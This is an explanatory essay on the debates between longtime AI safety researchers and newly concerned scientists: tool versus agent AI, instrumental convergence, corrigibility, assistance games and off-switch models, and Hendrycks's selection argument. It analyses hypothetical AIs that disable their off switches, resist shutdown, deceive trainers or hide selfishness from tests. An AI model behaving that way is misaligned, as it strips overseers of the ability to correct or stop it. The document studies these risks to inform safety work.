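# How longtime AI safety researchers answered the newly concerned scientists

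## The two groups and their shared concepts

In 2023 several eminent machine learning scientists, chiefly Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A smaller and far less famous group had argued this for years, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, or on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The newcomers brought scientific standing, and one commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* found it "uniquely useful" that the case came from an AI person instead of an AI safety person. The newcomers also brought plans for making AI safe. Longtime researchers welcomed these less warmly, because several of them thought the plans resembled ideas they had already judged inadequate. When Bengio published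 his first plan in May 2023, the LessWrong user who reposted it in *AI Scientists* (2023) introduced it as "very similar to historical Tool-AI proposals" and linked to an old essay against such proposals.

### The longtime researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, in 2000. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people, but within a few years he concluded that such a system would be dangerous by default. Nate Soares, a former software engineer, began running MIRI in 2015. The two wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that engineers grow AI systems through training rather than craft them, so nobody can make a system docile just by wanting it to be.

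Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, in 2009. Anyone can open an account there, and many people write under pseudonyms. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, allows comments only from approved members who work on alignment, but much of its material also appears on LessWrong. A forum critique of Bengio may therefore come from a professional with fifteen years' experience or from someone who joined last month. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer who publishes mostly on a personal website, wrote the old essay that was raised in response to Bengio's proposal.

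These people never shared a single doctrine. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized MIRI for neglecting the difference between an AI that gives advice and an AI that acts. He thought advice-giving AI should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarizes Yudkowsky's reply that such a system would be harder to build than Karnofsky supposed, and that it was not obvious that AI should or would develop that way. A commenter on *AI Scientists* later said that Bengio held roughly the view Karnofsky had held ten years before, and hoped that the same arguments would change his mind.

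Yudkowsky also disagreed with Paul Christiano, who worked on training language models from human feedback at OpenAI. In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect the first dangerous system to kill everyone. Christiano replied within weeks that he shared much of the worry, but that researchers could still learn from experiments and failures on weaker systems before the critical attempt, even if they had to get that attempt right. This disagreement matters for almost every plan the scientists later offered, since most depend on learning along the way.

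### The scientists

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Hinton worked for Google until he resigned in May 2023. Bengio stayed in academia in Montreal, where he founded the research institute now called Mila. He is now also scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing his design for a safe AI. LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for many years, rejected the other two's warnings about AI and has argued against them ever since.

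Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was described by Raffi Khatchadourian in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) as one of the most vocal supporters within AI of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide public. Russell was then telling colleagues that the missing breakthroughs in AI could come overnight, as one had in nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, took a walk, and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

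Dan Hendrycks fits neither group neatly. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley and became known in machine learning for widely used tests of language models, but he was publishing on safety well before 2023. In 2022 he co-founded the Center for AI Safety and, with Thomas Woodside, posted a series called *Pragmatic AI Safety* on the forums. He came to the forums as an academic who already believed there was a problem and had his own view of it.

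### Alignment, agents, tools and superintelligence

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The stock example of failure is Facebook, which once had its software select posts to maximize clicks and later dropped that goal because of how it affected the content people saw. The software increased clicks as instructed, but that didn't give its makers what they wanted.

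An agent is a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world, while a tool AI, or oracle, answers questions or makes predictions without goals of its own. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern borrows Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, a tool that scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. A self-driving car that works out the same route and then drives it is an agent. In Karnofsky's account, both programs first calculate which action would score highest, then the tool displays the result while the agent carries it out. On this view, the tool is safe because it does not carry out the action itself. Gwern replies that buyers want systems that act, and that systems able to act also become better at thinking.

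Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals all give an agent reason to survive, gain resources and resist being changed. Russell defended it in a 2019 Facebook thread with LeCun, Bengio, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. LeCun and Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied by describing a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance of switching it off, and the machine has a button that would switch off the person.

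Suppose delivered coffee is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches the machine off before it delivers. If the machine leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody has put hatred, ambition or fear of death into the machine.

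LeCun and Zador objected to the example's assumptions. Zador pointed out that people might retaliate. If pressing the button carries a risk *q* that somebody stops the machine anyway, the reward for pressing falls to 1 − *q*, and the machine presses only when *q* is smaller than *p*. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard, and in the toy case he is right, because a penalty for harming people removes the incentive to press if it is larger than *p*. But a penalty covers only what its designer thought of. Zador suggested that a very powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch, and Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Russell also cited Facebook's use of clicks as a case where capable people had given a powerful system the wrong objective. The example shows that a machine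 can protect itself without a survival instinct, but it can't settle what the two sides were really arguing about, which was whether real designers will fail to write good enough objectives.

Forum writers disagreed about how well the exchange had gone. Rob Bensinger, who handled communications at MIRI, nominated it for LessWrong's yearly review of its best posts. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* often sided with Russell and Bengio but opposed the nomination, arguing that the thread might disorient a newcomer.

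Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Chess programs already have that kind of lead in one game. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human partner left most of the play to the programs, but still helped a good deal by choosing among the moves they suggested. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, the human's mistakes increasingly decided games. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, strategy, programming and persuasion together, and a person checking its work might then be about as much use as the human partner in a modern chess team.

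### What Hinton and Bengio believed before 2023

In 2015, Hinton already expected AI to be misused, but he kept working on it. That year he gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting on machine learning in London, and afterwards Khatchadourian overheard him talking with Bostrom. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", by which he meant that political systems would use the technology to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." The phrase echoes Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb, that scientists go ahead with what is "technically sweet" and argue about its use later.

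Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. (Ten years later he based a proposal on the same image.) Hinton had thus already accepted much of the longtime researchers' case, but he did not think it was urgent. That had changed by 2023, when he left Google and told the New York Times that he used to think such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

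Bengio was the more hopeful of the two. V_V (2016), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, posted extracts from an interview with him in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. Bengio said that people underestimated how much science remained to be done, and that AI systems improved slowly, from millions of examples, with nothing like the runaway self-improvement some feared. He worried more about misuse than about computers taking over the world. V_V counted him among those who doubted that there was any imminent danger of extinction. Other readers thought this unfair, since Bengio had also said that society "ought to be talking about these things". David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, joined the thread and said that he had raised the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio's view had shifted. Krueger was pleased by the change in the field's attitude but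 doubted that it would go far or fast enough.

Bengio made the sharpest of his early statements in March 2019, when the New York Times profiled him. In the profile, which Gulf News reprinted as *He helped create AI, now he fears killer robots*, he supports a treaty against autonomous weapons but calls the "Terminator scenario" of machines turning on their makers "ridiculous". He argued that machines have no egos and do not long for freedom, and that people who fear a revolt are "projecting our psychology into the machines". This is a fair answer to the films, but it does not address the longtime researchers' argument, which applies even to machines without egos, such as the coffee machine.

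Bengio seems to have seen this by the end of the year. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he pressed LeCun to answer Russell and then summed up both positions. He found it unclear whether people could solve the problem of misaligned objectives, but reasonable to think they would in time. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. He still wanted to keep the discussion separate from Terminator stories and thought such machines were "not for tomorrow", but he judged it "not too early" to begin work. Quoting only the word "ridiculous" makes his later shift look more sudden than it was.

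### Why Bengio changed position

Bengio gave his fullest recent explanation in April 2026 to Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026). Wiblin first misquoted Bengio's 2019 remark, and Bengio objected. When Wiblin corrected the wording to "ridiculous", Bengio agreed that he had probably been talking about the Terminator scenario, including the time travel. Mainly, he said, he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was so distant that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it arrived.

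He said he could not plead ignorance. He had known of the risk of losing control of AI for more than a decade, had read some of the safety literature, including Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and had Krueger as a student. But he was working to make AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work". He added that money had nothing to do with it. Citing a Buddhist idea, he said that reason alone is too weak to overcome such a feeling and that it takes another feeling, which for him was love of his children. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, he could not live with the thought of simply carrying on, especially because he knew that the way neural networks are built makes them hard to control, particularly when developers train them by reward.

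Earlier evidence mostly supports this account, though it comes more than three years after the event and people tidy up their own histories. Krueger's 2016 comment confirms the conversations in the laboratory. Bengio told much the same story in 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, with more about what he saw and calculated. He read Russell's book before publication, understood its argument, and still believed that AI research was on a good course. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4, the next model, reasoned visibly better, probably without any new principle behind it. He had spent two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning such systems still lacked, so he had particular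 reason to think the remaining gap could close. His estimate for human-level AI fell from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

One of Hinton's arguments made the shorter estimate more alarming. Computers can copy what they have learned to one another at enormous speed, while human speech carries about 39 bits per second. A machine that had only matched the principles of human intelligence would therefore soon surpass human ability. Bengio also wrote that he often thought about a grandchild, who was 20 months old at the time.

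In 2023 he attributed his change of course mainly to the new estimate, and in 2026 mainly to the feeling. The two accounts are compatible if the estimate removed his excuse and the feeling made him act on arguments he had understood since 2019. This history is only partly flattering to the longtime researchers. Their case had reached one of the best-placed scientists in the field through a book and a student who kept raising it, but it took a commercial product to make him change course.

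Wiblin was uneasy with psychological explanations of people's views on AI. Critics say that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work matters, and he finds such explanations unpersuasive when they are aimed at him. Bengio agreed that somebody has to answer the arguments against precaution one at a time. He said he had looked for a good argument himself, talking to people who thought all would be well and hoping that one of them would reassure him. None did, and he began working on a remedy.

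## Russell's assistance games and MIRI's objection

Stuart Russell had proposed a remedy several years before Hinton and Bengio began looking for one. He and colleagues at Berkeley developed a mathematical model of a machine that serves a person's preferences without initially knowing what they are, and he presented the idea to the public in *Human Compatible* (2019). MIRI's researchers, who had been working on the same problem since before the Berkeley papers, thought the remedy would stop working once a machine became capable enough to be dangerous.

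### Corrigibility

MIRI wanted AI systems to have a property it called corrigibility, a readiness to let people correct them or switch them off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set out four requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It must repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve the programmers' control over any further systems it builds.

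They then tried to write a utility function for a machine with a shutdown button. A utility function scores possible outcomes, and the machine acts to get the highest score. The obvious approach gives the machine one score for doing its work and another for shutting down when somebody presses the button. If the shutdown score is too low, the machine can score higher by preventing the press, and if it is too high, by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. They could balance the two scores in a simple case, but they found no function that met all their requirements.

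In a few lines, they also dismissed the idea of leaving the machine uncertain about its own utility function, an idea Russell's group would soon develop. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

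### How an assistance game works

Russell's group started from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a person's goals from their behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two flaws in using it directly. A robot that watches someone get their morning coffee and adopts the preferences it infers will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The robot also learns very little from watching a person make coffee efficiently, because the person doesn't stop to show it other useful things, such as where the spare coffee is.

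They therefore modeled the problem as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The human knows the reward function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which it revises as it watches the human act. Both players receive the human's reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

In one of their examples, a woman wants paperclips and staples. She makes two items in any mix, and the robot, having watched her, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this choice at face value concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that takes the mix as a signal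 that she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the model to shutdown. The robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to the human. It can act at once, without consulting the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

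Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore waits, because the human's decision gives it useful information about whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

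Real people make mistakes. If the human errs 5 percent of the time, waiting in this example is still worth 5.5. But if the robot assigns probability 0.99 to +10 and 0.01 to −10, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting for the same human is worth about 9.4, so the robot overrides her. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks the action is probably good waits only when the human's error rate is lower than the probability it assigns to the action being bad.

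Sometimes that is the right behavior. The authors gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also warned designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot would be of little use. They conceded in their conclusion that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

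### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, the "problem of fully updated deference", concerns this last possibility. The uncertain robot in the earlier example might be able to find out for itself, by watching people and asking questions, whether the action is good. Disabling the switch, learning the answer and acting only if it is favorable would then be worth 6, minus any value lost in learning. Waiting for the human who errs 5 percent of the time is worth 5.5. If the loss from learning is less than 0.5, the robot does better by taking control. Once it has learned all it can, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer, and a robot that foresees this point has a reason to resist shutdown now.

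Scott Alexander turned the argument into a skit in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). A machine plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that it isn't sure of the color and that they will do better at getting it right. The machine asks what their favorite color is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

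The skit depends on the machine having learned something badly wrong. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, argued in his Alignment Newsletter that a robot with correct beliefs would know, by the time it had nothing left to learn, that people do not like being killed. Shah accepted that a robot might disable its off switch and keep observing. But it might then do nothing else until it understood why the human had wanted it off, which he thought "hardly a catastrophic outcome". He expected really bad results only if the robot became confident in the wrong reward function.

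### Carey's faulty robots

Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, had worked out that case two years earlier. In his *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Since both are more than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The sign error and the bad outcome coincide 5 percent of the time, which adds 2.5 to the expected loss. Nobody can gain more than 2 from the game, so the human should expect to lose by playing it.

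Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it too. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off when it does anything else, which raises the expected value to 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the state in which the button operates. A large reward for shutting down makes even a robot without the fault switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button would reduce its total reward, but fails if the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding it, for instance by using the button's parts for something else.

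Russell's group had already studied faulty models. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. They recommended richer models, and designs that err toward obedience for the time being. They also proposed a test in which the robot follows orders for a trial period, checks whether its model predicted them, and defers permanently if it did not. Carey answered with the example of a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Because it cannot tell the two apart, its model appears to predict the human's orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then does harm indefinitely.

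Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would still work if the rest of the program contained large errors. He did not conclude that assistance games were useless, and he thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within Russell's framework. His main point was that people need a shutdown button when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the robot's beliefs being right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a broad research agenda, cites Carey's result as a reason why uncertainty about reward may not be enough.

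### *Human Compatible* and its reviewers

Russell's book turned the model into three principles: a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Alexander reviewed the book warmly in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), partly because he thought Russell's standing would help the subject. In his view, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was an openly weird book by a philosopher, but he could imagine his own mother nodding along to Russell's. He asked readers who had never lost sleep over the problem to take his word that they might want to be "really grateful for the existence of Stuart Russell".

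Russell's book did not call for a halt to AI development. At the time, he gave a timeline for superintelligence of "say eighty years", though he later signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The economist Robin Hanson, in the Overcoming Bias post *Russell's Human Compatible*, read him as asking only for a few people to look into the problem.

Alexander also explained that the technical weak point is the prior, the set of probabilities the robot starts with. In one of Russell's examples, a robot gets excellent evidence that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's prior rules out that pattern, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to it. But if the prior allows every possibility, the robot may learn only what she wanted at a specific time and place, such as 12:08 on a particular morning in her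 bedroom.

Russell replied, in Shah's summary, that the robot should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could begin with simple hypotheses and bring in more complicated ones whenever the simple ones explain the data badly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation, and he did not see how it would handle preferences that change over time. He still considered it "quite a strong claim" that nobody could write down even a reasonable prior.

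Shah had a different worry, that powerful AI might come from learning alone, without the explicit reasoning machinery the book seems to expect, and that a system produced this way might not pursue the objective its designers chose. A reader of his review quoted the book's remark that if the task were to control a highly intelligent black box, "we would be toast". Shah's worry has held up well, because large neural networks are much closer to that black box than to the robots in the papers.

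### Russell and Yudkowsky answer each other

In 2022 Alexander got short replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. MIRI had complained that nobody knows how to build an assistance game into an AI. Russell answered that this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with more programmable methods. He also rejected the charge that learning preferences merely moves the problem up a level. He argued that writing down a method for finding square roots, and proving it correct, is real progress over guessing the root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky conceded that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he thought nobody had such a rule, and that even a perfect one would produce a machine that never needed correcting, not one that accepts correction.

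Russell and MIRI disagreed mainly about how a machine could settle on the wrong goal and how bad that would be. Russell thought MIRI had imagined a machine completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every other goal in advance. Yudkowsky answered that the machine need not be certain, because it stops deferring once it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering. Russell then supposed that the machine ends up with a goal slightly off the true one, so that people get 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that any rule anyone can currently state would end up so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

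Alexander did not say who was right, but he thought the main question was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no one could correct. Russell's 99.9 percent figure depends on a small mistake in the goal leading to a small loss, and Yudkowsky's prediction depends on nearly every mistake being fatal. Neither man proved his assumption. Carey's version of the objection requires a weaker assumption than Yudkowsky's, because someone can think a fatal mistake is unlikely and still want an off switch that would work if one occurred.

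The longtime researchers had posed this problem first, and the exchange over it set a pattern for the later disputes. An academic offers a formal model and proves that a machine built according to it will behave well. The longtime researchers mostly accept the proof, but ask what a much more capable machine would do if one of the model's assumptions were false.

### Later work

Both sides continued their research. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve assistance games that takes much less computation and no longer requires a perfectly rational human. On the other side, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to keep their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get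 it pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

MIRI restated its objection in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, excerpted in the LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. A machine that learns preferences may remove the mechanism that adjusts them, or manipulate people into preferences that are easy to satisfy. It may also predict which preferences it would end up with and adopt them immediately, ignoring the "frantically waving humans" who say they set it up wrong. The MIRI writers now wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem", to make it clearer that they and Russell were working on the same thing.

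*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes part of this precise. Suppose a robot has two candidate goals, and the human's best action under the true goal is also among the best under the false one. Seeing that action cannot make the robot certain of the true goal, even if the human acts perfectly. If the same actions are best under both goals, watching a perfect human does not change the robot's odds at all. The proposed remedy resembles the lesson of the paperclips and staples, in that the human chooses actions in order to teach and the robot interprets them as teaching. But the two-goal case assumes the true goal is already on the robot's list, while Carey's objection was about robots whose list leaves it out.

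## Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?

Russell and MIRI focused on a single machine and the people who build it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) asked what would happen when many developers compete to build many AIs. Some developers might build AIs that serve people faithfully, but he expected less scrupulous AIs from other developers to spread faster. Knowing how to build a safe AI would then not be enough, because competition would determine which AIs came into wide use.

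Hendrycks published the paper in March 2023 and wrote it for a wide audience instead of his usual machine learning readers. It quotes Hinton's 2015 remark about controlling more intelligent things, and a later version adds his newer remark that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

### The argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if nobody intends them to be.

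For the first premise, he relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes, and web browsers meet all three conditions. Google's Chrome spread because people preferred it, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

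AIs meet the conditions for natural selection too. An army and an advertising firm want different AIs, so there will be variety. Developers often build a new AI by modifying an old one, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. People then copy the AIs that serve them best. Hendrycks concludes that some selection is certain and that only its strength is in doubt. Selection will be strong if there are many different AIs, they change quickly, and their owners compete hard.

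Hendrycks expects fierce competition to push firms to hand decisions to AIs, because they are cheaper and faster than employees, and to drop human checks after months in which nobody needed to correct anything. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its own AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has every option the first one has, plus some profitable illegal ones. Armies face the same pressure. In Hendrycks's example, commanders may well accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they are certain to lose the war by holding the weapons back while the enemy does not.

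He also thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades, as developers have repeatedly accepted less understanding of their systems in return for better performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Its successors learned to play by themselves and became much stronger, but nobody could read their reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had not anticipated.

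In the second premise, Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that helps an AI, or AIs like it, spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon disappear, even though lions don't intend to spread their genes.

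Under this very broad definition, an AI that takes over somebody's job has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs as selfish when they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. The market plausibly favors selfishness in this sense, since replacing labor is a large part of what firms pay for. A catastrophe requires narrower traits, such as deceiving people, gathering power and resisting shutdown, and Hendrycks gives separate reasons to expect these. An AI integrated into a company's daily work is harder to switch off than a standalone one, so it is more likely to stay in use. And when trainers reward answers they believe to be true, an AI that knows more than they do gets more reward by telling them what they expect to hear.

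Animals also cooperate, and some sacrifice themselves for others. Hendrycks argues that the usual explanations for this behavior offer people little protection. One explanation is that animals trade favors, but they do so only while each side has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. Another is that animals help their relatives, but humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs. A third is that cooperative groups beat selfish ones, but Hendrycks argues that once people contribute nothing useful, a group made up only of AIs will beat one that includes people.

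Some hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three being true. For example, an AI that became convinced it should maximize total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

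Hendrycks's slides for *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* contrast his argument with earlier accounts of AI risk, in which a flaw in training gives one system a bad goal and that system destroys everyone. People who hold the older view fear a single fanatical machine, regard any misalignment as fatal and look for one airtight solution. Hendrycks expects many AIs to push people aside gradually, regards some misalignment as inevitable and hopes to reduce the danger with many partial measures. He thinks the paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a machine with a senseless goal, would do badly among rivals without such an obsession. MIRI's writers also appeal to evolution, but mainly as an analogy for how training shapes a single AI, while Hendrycks means that populations of AIs will literally evolve.

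### How strong is the selection?

Lewontin's conditions tell us whether selection happens at all. To find out how fast it changes a population, biologists use an equation that George Price published in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E(z′ − z)

Here z is how much of some trait a member of the population has, z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next. A member's fitness, f, is the number of copies it leaves, and f̄ is the average fitness, so f/f̄ is its relative fitness. Cov is covariance, which is positive when members with more of the trait also leave more copies. In the second term, z′ is the average amount of the trait among a member's copies, and E averages the difference between z′ and z over the population, weighting each member by the number of copies it leaves. The first term is the effect of selection. The second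 covers every change in the copying itself, such as mutation in animals, or retraining and redesign in AIs.

Suppose that 10 percent of AIs are selfish and that people copy them 1.1 times as often as the others. Let z be 1 for a selfish AI and 0 for any other, and assume that copying is perfect, so the second term is zero. The average fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01. The covariance is 0.1 × (1.1/1.01) − 0.1, or about 0.009, so the selfish share rises from 10 percent to about 10.9 percent in one round. The ratio of selfish AIs to others starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so selfish AIs make up half the population after about 23 rounds. That takes about 23 years if each round is a yearly product release, but only about a day if AIs copy and modify themselves every hour.

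If developers also find and delete half of the selfish copies in each round, the odds change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 a round, and after five rounds fewer than 1 percent of AIs are selfish. With a copying advantage of 1.1, the selfish share falls as long as developers delete more than one selfish copy in eleven. Retraining can also lower the share. If developers turn a tenth of the selfish copies into harmless ones, the second term becomes about −0.011, which outweighs the 0.009 from selection.

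All of this assumes that developers can tell which AIs are selfish. Suppose that out of every hundred AIs, nine are openly selfish and one is selfish but passes every test. Developers soon remove the nine, but the hidden type keeps its advantage of 1.1 and makes up half the population after about 47 rounds. Hendrycks argues, without numbers, that if a few AIs in a large population can hide their selfishness, people are less likely to switch them off, and concealment becomes more common. The rates in these examples are invented, but the examples show that his conclusion depends much more on how well people can recognize selfish AIs than on how big an advantage those AIs have.

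### Generations and perfect copies

Longtime researchers seem to have published little in direct reply to Hendrycks. The objection from their side most relevant to his first premise predates his paper by sixteen years. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replied to Perry Metzger, who had written that selection pressure exists wherever actors compete for limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky used Price's equation to examine how strong that pressure is.

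Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new companies, and sometimes go bankrupt. But much of a company's character comes from the people who run it, and they can't be duplicated when it spins off a new one. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of any selection more than four generations ago are lost. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so an advantage can last for millions of generations. That persistence matters because a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage may need 768 generations to spread, and only then can natural selection start to build on it with another gene.

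Yudkowsky concluded that people, by thinking, produce nearly all the complicated features of companies. Specifying such a feature may take hundreds of bits of information, while the market's verdict on who goes bankrupt adds only a handful. (To learn which of eight rivals survived is to learn three bits.)

AI models are files of numbers, which computers can copy exactly, so they don't have the inheritance problem that corporations do. But there have been few generations so far, and almost everything new in each one comes from engineers and the training process. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, competition between products has contributed very little to what goes on inside today's models. Hendrycks expects that to change once AIs design their successors, because many generations could then pass within minutes.

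A commenter under Yudkowsky's post described a quicker route to disaster. Yudkowsky was asking when evolution can build something complex, but a single round of selection can be disastrous without building anything. The commenter imagined tiny self-copying robots with a circuit that stops the copying after a while. If a mutation breaks the circuit in one robot, its descendants keep multiplying while all the others stop.

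The commenter's reply helps Hendrycks, but it also changes his argument. If training produces a few deceptive or power-seeking AIs, selection only has to spread them, but then it doesn't explain why they exist. The obvious candidate for an explanation is instrumental convergence, the argument longtime researchers had already been making.

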